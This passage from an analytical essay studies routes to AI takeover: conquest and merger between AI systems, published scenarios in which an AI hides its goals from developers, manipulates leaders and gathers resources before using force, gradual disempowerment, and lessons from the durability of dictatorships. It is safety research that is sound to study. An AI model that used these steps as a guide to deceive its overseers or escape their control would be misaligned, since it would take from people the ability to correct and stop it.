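Here p is the chance of success, R is the value of the rival's resources to the rival, s is the share of that value that survives the conquest, and C is what the attacker could gain by doing something else. Suppose R is 100, p is 0.8 and C is 40. If the rival is a law firm, most of its value lies in lawyers who would leave, so s might be only 0.2. The attacker would then expect to gain 16 from conquest, which is less than C, and it would do better to hire the firm. If the rival is an AI running on ordinary computers, s might be 0.9. The expected gain would then be 72, which is more than C, so the attacker would do better to conquer it.

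Conquest could be less attractive if the attacker would lose a valuable trading partner or if other agents might band together to punish it. Threatening a weaker AI might also take fewer resources than conquering it, in which case the stronger AI would control its actions and leave it in existence. But Hoffman notes that an AI that was weaker overall but specialised in conflict could seize the resources of a stronger one that had neglected its defences. Agents might therefore all arm themselves even if they would all prefer peaceful trade.

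Replacement can also happen without an attack. Suppose a hospital lets an AI manage its software. The AI finds that the separate systems for scheduling, ordering and billing work badly together, and it replaces them one by one with copies of itself. Each change might be an improvement. But the hospital ends up with one decision-maker instead of four, and none of the old systems is left to flag a bad order.

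### Merger of goals

Two AI systems that want to avoid a fight might agree to merge. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared them with two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and cope with not knowing what the other knows. Merging avoids some of these problems, but managers and staff may pursue their own interests instead of the company's. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive for AI systems, which could create a third AI to act for both of them.

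A later post by Dai, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, describes how AI systems might merge by combining their utility functions, the formulas for how much each values every possible outcome. Robin Hanson hoped that robots would keep a law that also protects humans because they needed it among themselves. That hope would be weaker if robots could merge, because they would then have less need for courts.

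Hoffman applies the idea to surrender. If the weaker agent has 30% of the pair's resources, the stronger one could change its goals so that it wants to spend between 0% and 30% of the total on what the weaker one valued. Both might agree to this to avoid a war. Suppose one AI holds 70 units of resources and the other holds 30. A war would destroy 20 units, and the stronger AI would have a 90% chance of winning the remaining 80.

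| Outcome | Stronger AI | Weaker AI |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 70 | 30 |
| War, on average | 0.9 × 80 = 72 | 0.1 × 80 = 8 |
| Merger that gives the weaker AI's goals a share of s% | 100 − s | s |

The weaker AI prefers the merger to war if s is more than 8. The stronger AI prefers it if 100 − s is more than 72, so s must be less than 28. Any merged goal that gives the weaker AI between 8% and 28% of the total is better than war for both. If they equally split the 20 units they save by avoiding war, the weaker AI's share is 18%. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* cites an argument by the political scientist James Fearon that two fully informed states should always prefer a settlement to a war, and that the settlement should roughly match each side's chance of winning. That would give the weaker AI about 10%.

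Every share in this range is worse for the weaker AI than peace, which would leave it with 30 units. It would agree only because it expected an attack, so the stronger AI would control its actions first and then absorb it. A merger could also be voluntary if it increased the total. For example, if the two AIs saved enough on guards and contracts to raise the total to 110 units, both would do better than under peace as long as the weaker AI's share was between about 27% and 36%.

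### Where the bargain could fail

The example assumes that both AI systems agree about the odds and the damage, value each additional unit as much as the last, and can make a binding agreement, and that nobody else interferes. If the weaker AI thought its chance of winning was above 35%, it would expect more than 28 units from war, and no merger would satisfy both.

The range of acceptable mergers also depends on how much each unit is worth to the AIs. Suppose the weaker AI wants only to finish a project that needs 25 units. A 10% share would then be worthless to it, and it would rather take its 10% chance of winning a war. The acceptable mergers would shrink to those that give it between 25% and 28%.

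#### Checking the other side's goals

Neither AI exists after a merger, so neither could enforce the agreement if the merged AI ignored the weaker one's goals. If the weaker AI expects to get 8% from war, it would accept a 10% share only if it were more than 80% sure that the merged AI would honour the deal (0.8 × 10 = 8). With a 25% share, it would have to be only 32% sure. The stronger AI therefore has to offer a larger share when the weaker one has more doubt, and with enough doubt no deal is possible.

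Two AI systems could try to solve this by building the third one together, in a place both could watch, and handing over their resources in stages. But once the weaker AI had handed over half its resources, it would have only 15 units left and a much smaller chance of winning if the stronger AI cheated.

Today's AI systems would find it even harder to combine their utility functions, because they do not contain a separate formula for their goals. Researchers cannot reliably read a model's values from its internal settings, and a model that behaves well in tests could behave differently later. Future systems might have goals that are easier to inspect, but for now combining utility functions is more an ideal than a procedure. AI systems that belong to different companies also cannot promise each other much if their owners can still retrain them or shut them down.

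#### Victims that destroy their own value

Hoffman suggests that an AI could protect itself by arranging for its software or hardware to become useless if anyone conquered it. In the example, a little extra destruction would be enough to deter an attack. The stronger AI has 70 units in peace and expects 72 from war, so it stands to gain only 2. If the weaker AI could destroy 3 more units when it lost, the stronger one would expect 0.9 × 77 = 69.3 from war, which is less than it has in peace. The stronger AI could not then credibly threaten war, so the weaker AI would have no reason to accept less than 30%.

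The defence becomes harder as the gap in strength grows. If the stronger AI were 99% certain of winning a war that destroyed only 5 units, the weaker one would have to be able to destroy about 24 of its 30 units. It would also have to set up the destruction in advance, because an AI that had already lost would gain nothing by carrying it out. Some things are also hard to take back. For example, if the attacker had already copied the weaker AI's best ideas, it would still have them after the weaker AI's computers were wiped.

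#### Disagreement among copies

Hoffman assumes that agents with the same goals will cooperate well enough to count as a single agent. If this were wrong, an AI that filled the world with copies of itself might create new rivals.

The Hugging Face agents are a partial test. They shared discoveries freely, and METR did not notice any of them trying to free-ride on the others' work. But they also got in each other's way, like members of an organisation who sometimes ignore its rules. One complained that somebody reckless or malicious had overwritten shared work despite its request to wait. Another gave the group about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and took the silence as consent. After a case of mistaken identity, at least 19 agents began using cryptographic signatures to prove who had sent a message.

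Part of the explanation is that identical systems can have different goals. "Pass my test" means something different to each copy, just as identical twins who each want to win the same race have conflicting goals. A goal such as "make as much steel as possible" would be the same for every copy. The copies could still disagree about how to achieve it because they would have different information, but they could settle such disagreements by sharing it. Hoffman's assumption is therefore more plausible for copies whose goals don't refer to the copy pursuing them, provided that the goals stay the same as the copies learn.

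### Convergence on the same values

Bostrom suggests that a singleton could also form without conquest or a deal if everyone came to hold the same basic values. He counts these values, together with everyone who holds them, as a single agency in a broad sense. He also imagines a moral code that requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough agents had adopted it and could check who was complying, the rest would have a selfish reason to join.

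AI systems could converge in a less thoughtful way, by learning from one another's output or from the same judge. Experiments on subliminal learning suggest this would happen mostly within families of related models. It might still matter a great deal if a few families did most of the world's work.

Convergence is only a borderline case of absorption. Two judges who share every value remain two people, and each can notice a mistake the other has missed. They would act as one agent only if their values settled every question on which they might oppose each other. A code that requires honesty, for instance, leaves its followers free to compete for the same land. Bostrom says a singleton may contain many independent agents with goals of their own, as a liberal democracy does.

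There are also reasons to doubt that values will converge very far. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that people agree as much as they do partly because health, wealth and autonomy are useful for almost any goal. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter can both support a hospital. If technology gave everyone as much health and wealth as they could use, these two people would disagree about what to do with the remaining resources. The same may be true of AI systems. Two of them might cooperate for years on building power stations because both need electricity, and only later disagree about how to use it.

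### Absorbing a person

An AI could absorb a person's role, although it could not overwrite a human brain as it might overwrite a program. If an AI takes over every decision a judge used to make, it has replaced her as a decision-maker in the court without changing any of her opinions. An institution is therefore easier to absorb than the people in it. A ministry could keep its name and building while an AI replaced its staff one at a time, until no human decided anything there.

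People would be easier to absorb if they could become software. Bostrom mentions the possibility of uploading a human mind to a computer and then enhancing it. Someone who controlled that computer might be able to copy, edit or delete the mind. Hoffman adds that the mind's skills might be inseparable from its goals. A conqueror who wanted an uploaded surgeon's skill might then have to keep the surgeon's goals too, which would make editing the mind less useful.

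A living person might also merge with an AI gradually. Imagine a woman with a brain implant that first suggests words, then plans, and finally whole decisions. As long as she can overrule it, the implant is an adviser, even if she rarely does so. If it directed her speech and movements regardless of what she thought, it would have absorbed her as an agent in the world, though she might still be conscious and unhappy about it. The hardest case is when she and the implant never disagree. If her own judgement still works but has come to favour the implant's advice, the implant controls her motives, and a bereavement or a new friend might change her mind. If the implant now judges for her, she has no judgement of her own left to change. Observers might be unable to tell these two cases apart, and nobody has built an implant that could produce either.

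### Does a merged agent dominate anyone?

An agent can be dominant only over another agent. Before the merger in the example, the stronger AI could threaten war to make the weaker one give up most of its resources. After the merger, neither exists separately, so neither can dominate the other. An AI that absorbed every other agent within reach would therefore be a singleton without dominating anyone.

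AI systems could instead create something that dominated all of them. In a reply to a reader, Hoffman imagines that most AI systems agree to share power and jointly design an overseer. It can take over any of them at will, but it only enforces the agreement. Its makers keep their own goals and make their own decisions. But once it is running, none of them can remove it, so it is dominant even though they all consented to it and it wants nothing for itself.

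A merger would matter most to those outside it. Suppose that people in the example hold 45 units of resources. While the two AI systems are separate, people and the weaker AI together have 75 units against the stronger one's 70, so they can hold it in check. After the merger, people have lost their only ally and have 45 units against the merged AI's 100. This happens without the merged AI threatening them or changing what they want, and both original systems may have agreed to the deal freely.

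## How published takeover scenarios combine the routes

Researchers have written step-by-step accounts of how an AI takeover could happen, an exercise security engineers call threat modelling. Most of these scenarios combine several routes. For example, an AI might first deceive its developers, later merge with a rival, and use force only at the end. Five published accounts differ in which route comes first, and in one of them nobody seizes power.

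### Secret preparation, then a strike

In Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an AI improves itself until it is far better than people at strategy, hacking and persuasion. During a covert phase, it hides its goals and cooperates with its developers. If they keep it on an isolated computer, it might talk them into connecting it to the internet or find a technical way out. It then gathers resources. Once the AI is strong enough to stop hiding, an overt phase begins, which might start with a direct attack on humanity.

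The covert phase relies mostly on deception, because the developers still want a safe and useful system and wrongly think they have one. The attack uses force, but people have already lost their last chance to stop the AI by then, since an AI that planned well would not reveal itself while they could still stop it.

### From a research lab to a merged AI

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, tell a similar story with names and dates. A fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI agents to automate most of its research. This makes progress ten times as fast and leads to Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher. The story has two endings, and in one of them AI takes over:

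| Step | Route |
|---|---|
| OpenBrain hands most of its research to AI agents | None yet, since people choose this freely |
| Agent-4 hides its real goals and designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve them | Deception |
| Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to the company and the government | Deception and influence over what leaders want |
| The government lets AI systems run robot factories, to keep up with China | Control of resources, with official consent |
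| The American and Chinese AI systems agree to replace themselves with a single new one, which people take for a peace treaty | Absorption |
| The new AI kills nearly everyone once robots can run the economy | Force |

The last clear chance to stop this comes in 2027, when a committee sees evidence that Agent-4 is working against its developers and has to decide whether to keep using it. The committee keeps using Agent-4, and the killing comes years later, when nobody can resist any more. In the other ending, the committee slows down and people keep control.

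### Useful first, uncontrollable later

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expected something less sudden. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) has two parts. In the first, AI systems become very good at reaching goals that are easy to measure, and these goals drift away from what people want. A police force that relied on AI to reduce reported crimes might end up hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. Investors would own shares in ever more profitable companies, but their advisers would manipulate them into thinking their money was making a difference. People would really get richer for a while, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed something had gone wrong.

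In the second part, training also produces some systems that try to expand their own influence. At first they do this by being useful and looking harmless. They earn money for their owners, give sensible policy advice and help people feel happy. Developers who favoured systems that seemed trustworthy would also favour the influence-seekers that were best at appearing trustworthy.

As society automates more of its work, people eventually become unable to recover if many systems fail together. The influence-seekers then have less reason to behave well. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might start a chain of failures. There might also be no visible catastrophe, and generals might find one day that nothing happens when they give an order.

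The systems in this story start with honest service and trade, move on to deception, and finish in control of institutions and weapons. One commenter on Christiano's post worried that readers wrongly pictured a takeover without robot armies, since any effective army would be robotic by then. As in Bostrom's story, people lose the ability to recover before the systems turn on them. They might get no warning, because if they fix every small failure promptly, they may never see a medium-sized one.

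### Disempowerment without a plot

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain how people could lose control without any AI plotting against them. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons: people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and these systems need human labour and thought to function. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. If machines did most of the work, people would lose the influence that comes from being needed, and their deliberate steering would also weaken.

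Pay for human labour has made up about 60% of the US economy for over a century, and people have money mainly because somebody needs their work. But a company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose to one that lets AI decide faster. People who expect a machine to take over a job also have less reason to train for it, which makes the machine more necessary.

People could lose influence while growing richer. If they start with all the income in an economy, and their income doubles while the economy grows twentyfold, they can buy twice as much but control only a tenth of the spending. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run companies outbid people for land and energy until many people cannot afford what they need to live.

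**Culture.** Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas could keep such an ideology alive. Kulveit and colleagues give a harmless early example of an idea that machines reproduce easily. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like a moody character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations and newspapers wrote about them, so Sydney entered the training data of later models. Meta's Llama 3.1 could take on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

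Like Davidson and colleagues, Kulveit and colleagues expect a government with AI staff and revenue from AI to depend less on its citizens. They add that the need for educated workers and motivated soldiers has encouraged governments to build schools and extend political rights. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean.

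One might hope that the state would correct the economy, or that voters would correct the state. Kulveit and colleagues reply that influence can flow between them whether or not it helps people, as when tobacco companies used their money to shape both policy and public attitudes. The table applies their six kinds of influence to AI:

| Influence | How it could weaken people's hold |
|---|---|
| Economy on culture | Companies that invest heavily in AI already own most of the largest social media sites, and could promote a favourable view of it |
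| Economy on state | AI companies could fund campaigns and lobby against limits on AI |
| State on economy | Governments could change the law so that AI systems can own property |
| State on culture | Governments could use AI to decide what people may say and what schools teach |
| Culture on state | Voters who get their news from AI systems could elect politicians who want more automation |
| Culture on economy | People who see AI systems as friends could stop objecting when companies replace workers with them |

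A sensible remedy can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. This helps people who have lost their jobs, but they now depend on the government's payments, while the government no longer depends on their taxes. If voters then get more power over the government to protect those payments, whoever shapes voters' opinions also becomes more powerful.

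This scenario contains all three kinds of change. People lose their jobs and bargaining power but still want the same things, AI-written culture then changes what they want, and AI systems replace the people who make decisions in companies and ministries. Kulveit and colleagues do not identify a point of no return and leave the location of any tipping points as a question for research.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for sharing the assumption that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. This is a real gap, because mass unemployment might cause riots, or a collapse in consumer spending that left AI companies short of money. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that AI could help a state prevent unrest, and that the economy could increasingly serve AI systems instead of people. Unrest would therefore be much more likely to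 stop the process if it came while the police and most customers were still human.

### Is this control by an AI?

In gradual disempowerment, humans lose power, but no AI has to control them and nothing has to become dominant. Control means getting others to act as one wishes, and this scenario doesn't require an AI to wish for anything. Managers replace staff with AI to cut costs, and ministers automate their departments to keep up with other countries.

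It is less clear whether a large group of automated companies would count as a dominant agent. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, imagine a "production web" of companies that prefer to deal with one another because people are too slow. If these companies also lobbied successfully against every attempt to put people back in charge, they would together be getting their way and stopping others from displacing them, although none of them had planned it. The web could reasonably be called a dominant agent if the companies consistently acted together, but if they mostly competed, it would be more like a market, which has no goals of its own.

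Gradual disempowerment could also make a deliberate takeover easier. An AI with its own goals would find banks, ministries and armies already running on AI, perhaps with only a few human supervisors left to deceive.

### Persuasion as the first step

In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, an essay for Forethought's newsletter, Linch (2026) argues that superhuman persuasion is a key ability in many of the earliest and most likely routes to takeover. Linch uses "persuasion" broadly to include lying, misleading people with true facts, and changing their preferences, sense of identity or beliefs about what others will do. The term therefore covers both deception and control of motives, but not crude threats or payments. A superhuman persuader would be substantially better than, for example, Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, but would not have to hypnotise anyone.

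One of Linch's examples is making each general believe that all the others support a coup. An AI could use this to gain an army's help before it had any weapons of its own. More generally, it might win over or deceive people in authority, get resources through them, and later use those resources directly. People would probably lose the ability to stop it when those who could order a shutdown no longer wanted to, or wrongly believed nobody would support them.

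Chatbots already beat skilled human persuaders in short written conversations, but Linch thinks mid-2026 systems are still somewhere between an ordinary person and a professional at persuasion in the outside world, which includes long relationships and building movements. One reason is that industries that depend on persuasion have adopted AI much more slowly than software engineers have. This evidence is indirect, because a company may have other reasons to keep human salespeople.

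### Why influence might come before force

Several of these scenarios suggest that influence would come first and force later. The argument for this order, which is partly an inference from them, is:

1. An AI with no hardware of its own needs people to supply computers, electricity and money.
2. It cannot yet force them, and a failed threat would give them a reason to shut it down.
3. It therefore has to get their cooperation by being useful, deceiving them or changing what they want.
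4. Their cooperation can bring it control of computers, factories and weapons.
5. Once these work without human help, people's refusal matters much less and force becomes safer for the AI.

The fewer people an AI has to threaten, the more likely it is that none of them will report it. Suppose an AI needs help from ten people and threatens each of them, and each independently has a 30% chance of reporting the threat. The chance that nobody reports it is about 3% (0.7¹⁰). If automation reduces the number of people needed to two, the chance rises to 49%.

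The cooperation need not involve trickery. In *Persuasion as Market Making*, Binder (2026) argues that the easiest way to persuade people is to find something that is in their interests and show them the evidence. An AI could be superhumanly good at finding deals that benefit both sides. If it kept a small share of the gains from millions of such deals, it could become very rich at this stage without deceiving or manipulating anyone or changing anyone's values.

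#### Skipping persuasion

An AI might also get resources without anyone's cooperation. *Attack graphs for AI takeover* (Morgan S, 2026) starts with a small number of AI copies running unmonitored inside their developer's network. They get more of the company's computing power by hacking, then reach the internet and obtain money, all while avoiding detection. A wildly superintelligent AI might skip most of the later steps by inventing a technology that people could not counter.

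In the November 2026 interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano argued that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still have abilities that left people with very little chance of controlling it. If so, an AI might not need to spend years in public use as a helpful adviser. But it would still have to affect the world outside the data centre, and until robots could do the physical work, it would need people to help it, knowingly or not.

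#### Skipping force

Force may also be unnecessary. In Kastner's scenario, the head of an AI company rises to power with the help of a superintelligent AI. Kastner replaced an earlier version's military coup with a gradual political rise through persuasion, reasoning that an AI able to defeat the human military with robots could probably take power by less heavy-handed means. There is also no battle in Christiano's story of the ignored order or in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

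The order is even reversed in Davidson's example of the president whose coup succeeds with robot soldiers that an AI controls.

#### Automated research first

Linch wrote most of the essay before a series of reports in November 2026 on how much AI was speeding up AI research. In a note at the top, Linch now considers it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion will arrive before fully automated AI research. A contributor to *Slightly super persuasion will do* gives one reason why persuasion might come later. People evolved to be good at persuasion because it has long helped them to have children, but there was little evolutionary pressure to be good at mathematics or programming. Machines may therefore have further to go to surpass people at persuasion. The contributor is unsure, because language models are already fairly persuasive.

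*AI 2027* has the same order, with research first and political influence later. The AI's first supporters are its own developers, who give it more computing power because it does good research. It might later become superhuman at hacking, persuasion and weapons design within a short time, and could use whichever suited its situation. This weakens the claim that persuasion has to come first, but not the more modest claim that an AI has to acquire things people own before it can do without people, whether by persuading, deceiving or hacking them or by accepting what they hand over.

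### How well does the evidence support these scenarios?

Bengio and colleagues distinguish active from passive loss of control, and the evidence for the two differs. AI systems actively undermine human oversight in Bostrom's book, the second part of Christiano's post and *AI 2027*, while *Gradual Disempowerment* describes the passive kind.

Bengio and colleagues say that active loss of control requires AI systems with the necessary abilities, a tendency to use them against human control, and an environment that provides the opportunity. In February 2026 they judged that AI showed early signs of these abilities, but not at the level needed. Agents still lost track of long tasks, and models could not reliably get through the identity checks needed to rent computers for copies of themselves.

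That assessment predates the attack on Hugging Face in July. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN Scientific Panel on AI concluded that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and a permissive environment had now occurred together in a real system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned that stopping this incident did not prove that people would keep control of more capable agents. The incident is evidence for the scenarios' early steps, in which agents get access they should not have. It is much weaker evidence on whether agents could go on to acquire factories or a government's trust.

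In October 2026, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that takeover scenarios rely on. They asked whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, covered it fully and would apply outside the laboratory. They rated the evidence as follows:

- **Weakly plausible:** agency, persuasion, strategic deception, self-preservation, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a system is scored) and goal misgeneralisation (learning a different goal from the intended one).
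- **Speculative:** autonomous replication, because the two studies disagreed.
- **Weakly implausible:** situational awareness, meaning that a model knows what it is and what circumstances it is in.

These ratings describe the quality and direction of the evidence, so "weakly plausible" does not mean that takeover is improbable. The studies also tested systems from mid-2025 or earlier. The rating for situational awareness is the least secure, because it changes direction if the reviewers score more generously and because Bengio and colleagues report that newer models regularly detect when someone is testing them.

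Uuk and colleagues did not combine the ratings into an estimate for takeover, because nobody knows how the properties would work together. Testing the properties separately also cannot show whether influence would come before force. Realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to run responsibly.

Their review leaves out passive loss of control, which is supported by a different kind of evidence. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which doctors became about 6% worse at finding tumours without AI after a few months of using it. The study supports one step in the gradual scenario, in which people lose skills they might need to take back a task, but it falls far short of showing that whole societies would lose control.

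Expert forecasts show how seriously some researchers take the danger, but they do not fill these gaps. Christiano told Patel that the risk of an AI takeover in the following year looked more like 10% than 1%. Other experts consider a takeover implausible, either because they think AI will never have the necessary abilities or because they think monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour.

### Why detailed stories can mislead

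Sceptics have good reason to distrust vivid scenarios. Each added detail can make a story easier to picture, but it also makes it less likely, because one more thing has to happen. Judging the detailed version more probable is a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. If each of the six steps in the *AI 2027* table had an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the whole sequence would have only a 26% chance (0.8⁶). Christiano himself wrote that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely".

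Takeover can be much more likely than any one story about how it happens. Ten mutually exclusive stories with a 2% chance each would add up to a 20% chance. Morgan S notes that the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the number of branching points.

Sceptics can reply that these stories often share a step. If all ten required an AI with harmful long-term goals, and the chance of anyone building one were 5%, their combined probability could not exceed 5%. Doubting that shared step is therefore a much stronger objection than finding one plot far-fetched. But the objection does not apply to the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which does not require such an AI.

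Agreement between scenarios is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the writers read one another's work. Kulveit and colleagues, for example, cite both Bostrom and Christiano. And because a takeover story has to end with a takeover, its author may be tempted to make the defenders slow or foolish.

Morgan S suggests borrowing the attack graph from computer security. An attack graph shows the steps an attacker might use and which steps lead to which, so it covers many possible paths rather than a single story. Defenders can then look for a step that many paths share, such as AI copies running unmonitored inside a company, and concentrate on blocking it.

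This would help less with gradual disempowerment, where there is no attacker to block. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from more capable AI to its widespread use, then to lost jobs and people who cannot afford to live. Much of the protection on that path would have to come after AI is in use, by managing how society adopts it and making sure people's basic needs are met.

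## Which kind of control lasts

An AI that gained power by any of these paths would have to keep it. Control of actions tends to fail suddenly rather than fade slowly, as control of motives tends to do. This difference follows from a simple model of obedience.

### Sudden collapse and slow decay

Suppose an AI runs a town and forbids people to meet without permission. Each resident gains 10 by disobeying and loses 50 if the AI's police catch them. If p is the chance of arrest, disobeying is worth:

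10 − 50p

Residents therefore obey as long as p is at least 20%. If p falls to 10%, disobeying is worth 5 and everyone disobeys at once. The AI may get no warning, because people behave the same way when the chance of arrest is 21% as when it is 90%.

Now suppose the AI changes what residents want, so that they gain only 4 by disobeying. An 8% chance of arrest is then enough to deter them. If they gain nothing, the AI needs no police.

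But if people with the old wants replace 5% of the residents each year, the share whose wants the AI has changed falls to 0.95ᵗ after t years, which is 77% after five years, 60% after ten, and less than half after about 14. The AI would have plenty of time to respond, for instance by teaching the newcomers. If it won over 80% of them, the share would never fall below 80%.

Wants and opinions can also fade within the same person. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the chatbots' effect on opinions was gone within months. An AI that relied on controlling motives would have to keep renewing that control, or change something deeper than an opinion about policy.

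The police can also arrest only a limited number of people at once. Suppose the town has 1,000 residents and the police can arrest 100 of them in a day. If 200 people disobey on the same day, each has a 50% chance of arrest. If more than 500 do, the chance falls below 20% and disobeying is worth the risk.

| Gain from disobeying | Chance of arrest needed | Number who must disobey together |
|---|---|---|
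| 10 | 20% | More than 500 |
| 4 | 8% | More than 1,250, which is more than the whole town |
| 0 | None | Nobody wants to |

A partial change in wants can therefore protect an AI from a revolt that its police could not stop, but it can also hide a slow decay that makes a sudden collapse possible. If newcomers who gain 10 from disobeying gradually replace residents who gain 4, about 512 people have the old wants after 14 years. If they all disobeyed on the same day, each would have a 19.5% chance of arrest, just low enough to make disobeying worthwhile. Until that day, nobody watching the streets would have seen any change.

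### Fear and loyalty

Human rulers usually combine the two kinds of control, and their record is the best evidence on how long each lasts. In *The Tinpot and the Totalitarian*, the economist Ronald Wintrobe (1990) modelled two extreme kinds of dictator who stay in power through repression and loyalty. A tinpot wants palaces and Swiss bank accounts, and spends as little as possible on staying in office. A totalitarian wants as much power over the population as possible. In the model, a weaker economy leads a tinpot to repress more and a totalitarian to repress less.

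Loyalty lowers what people gain by disobeying. If hard times reduced loyalty and raised that gain from 4 to 10, a tinpot would have to raise the chance of arrest from 8% to 20% to keep order. Times Higher Education's *Purge to succeed*, a review of Wintrobe's later book, reports his view that the Shah of Iran made the classic tinpot's mistake by easing repression as the economy worsened. A totalitarian, by contrast, already uses as much repression as the population's loyalty allows. Growth makes people more loyal, which lets him repress more, and a slump forces him to repress less.

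Wintrobe's article derived these predictions but did not test them. Islam and Winer (2001), in *Tinpots, Totalitarians (and Democrats)*, compared economic growth with ratings of civil liberties and political rights, and found that the relationship differed significantly between the types of regime, as the theory implies. This supports Wintrobe's distinction, but it does not show which type lasts longer. Loyalty in his sense also does not have to come from changed wants, because a ruler can buy it with jobs and favours, and may lose it when the money runs out.

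Repression also makes loyalty harder to see, a problem that political scientists call the dictator's dilemma. Secret police can stop unrest early, but they give everybody a reason to fake support, so the ruler is less sure who is a threat. An AI that ruled by threats would have the same problem unless it could find out what people really thought.

### From terror to spin

Many dictators have become less violent since the 1980s. In *Informational Autocrats* (2019), Guriev and Treisman used more than 950 sources to study leaders who came to power in non-democracies after 1945 and lasted at least five years. They also recorded which non-democracies had an official ideology.

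| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders with more than ten political killings a year | 62% of those who took power in the 1980s | 28% of those who took power in the 2000s |
| Leaders with more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year | 59% (1970s) | 16% (2000s) |
| Leaders accused of torturing political prisoners | 96% (1980s) | 74% (2000s) |
| Non-democracies with an official ideology | 42% in 1983 | About 20% in the 1990s and 2000s |

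The counts of killings and prisoners are rough, but better reporting probably does not explain the decline. Human rights groups have become more thorough, which should have made recent dictators look worse.

These figures point mostly to a move toward deception, rather than from control of actions to control of motives. Guriev and Treisman argue that Hitler and Stalin tried to reshape people's goals and values, whereas newer autocrats such as Hugo Chávez in Venezuela tried mainly to convince people of their own competence. Many rulers thus gave up on changing what people wanted at about the same time as they gave up on terror. One reason may be that the two work together, since an ideology that treats opponents as evil helps motivate the people who have to punish them.

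Rule by deception can fail as quickly as rule by fear. In Guriev and Treisman's model (*A theory of informational autocracy*, 2020), citizens overthrow a ruler once they conclude that he is incompetent. A small, well-informed elite already knows the truth, so the ruler has to censor its messages or buy its silence. In Ukraine in 2000, a tape that seemed to implicate President Leonid Kuchma in a journalist's killing set off protests that eventually led to the Orange Revolution.

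Less violent dictators seem to have safer retirements. Among those who left office between 1946 and 2013, 36% of leaders with no recorded political killings were in exile, in prison or dead within a year, compared with 86% of those with more than 10,000 killings a year. Guriev and Treisman do not claim that restraint caused the safer exits. Their figures also leave out dictators who fell within five years and those still in office, so they are weak evidence about how long each kind of rule lasts.

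Violence does not always backfire either. Guriev and Treisman cite a study of 46 crackdowns on unarmed protests that each killed more than 25 people. The violence led more people to mobilise in 30% of cases, and members of the security forces defected in 17%, so in most cases the study recorded neither effect.

Some rulers have gone back to ruling by fear. In a 2023 Project Syndicate interview, *Sergei Guriev Says More…*, Guriev said that Vladimir Putin's approval rating reached about 90% after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 but had sunk to 59% by May 2020. Putin hoped for another quick victory in Ukraine in 2022, and when it did not come, he turned to comprehensive censorship and crude repression. Nicolás Maduro had made a similar change in Venezuela after succeeding the more charismatic Chávez.

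Guriev calls such a reversal a sign of weakness, and it does show that the ruler's popularity is weak. But a ruler who keeps a police force in reserve can survive the failure of his propaganda. An AI that governed mainly by deception might likewise last longer if it also controlled weapons or the electricity supply.

### Why 1989 was a surprise

Public obedience can make a hated government look secure. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) distinguishes what people privately want from what they say they want. In Kuran's model, each person weighs the rewards and punishments for taking a side in public against the discomfort of hiding their real views. As the opposition appears to grow, joining it becomes more rewarding. Like Hume, Kuran thought a government's power rests on opinion, though in his model it is the opinion people express in public.

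A small example shows how quickly this can change. Suppose ten people are unhappy with their government. The first will protest alone. The second and third will each join once two others are protesting, the fourth once three are, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for the other nine. Only the first person protests. Now suppose the second becomes a little braver and is willing to join just one other protester. The second joins the first, then the third joins them, then the fourth, until all ten are protesting, even though only the second person's attitude has changed.

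In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah's position to be very secure, but he fled Iran 16 months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately doubted that it would succeed. In December 1978 his lieutenants were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired.

Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) applied the theory to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe in 1989. Kuran arranged for a German polling institute to ask East Germans a few months later whether they had expected a peaceful revolution, and about three-quarters said it had taken them completely by surprise. This is fairly strong evidence of surprise, because people usually exaggerate how well they foresaw events. Governments had also hidden what they knew. Czechoslovakia's official bulletin on public opinion carried a warning to researchers not to show it even to their friends.

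Other accounts give people's hidden opinions a smaller part:

- **Soviet force.** The Nation's *Empire Falls* describes a common story in which communism fell once that force was gone and party leaders had lost confidence in their right to rule, though it warns that the history is messier.
- **Plots.** According to *Streets and Crowds in (Post-) Communist Romania*, officials, retired generals and secret police officers had been plotting against Nicolae Ceaușescu, and they took advantage of a spontaneous uprising.
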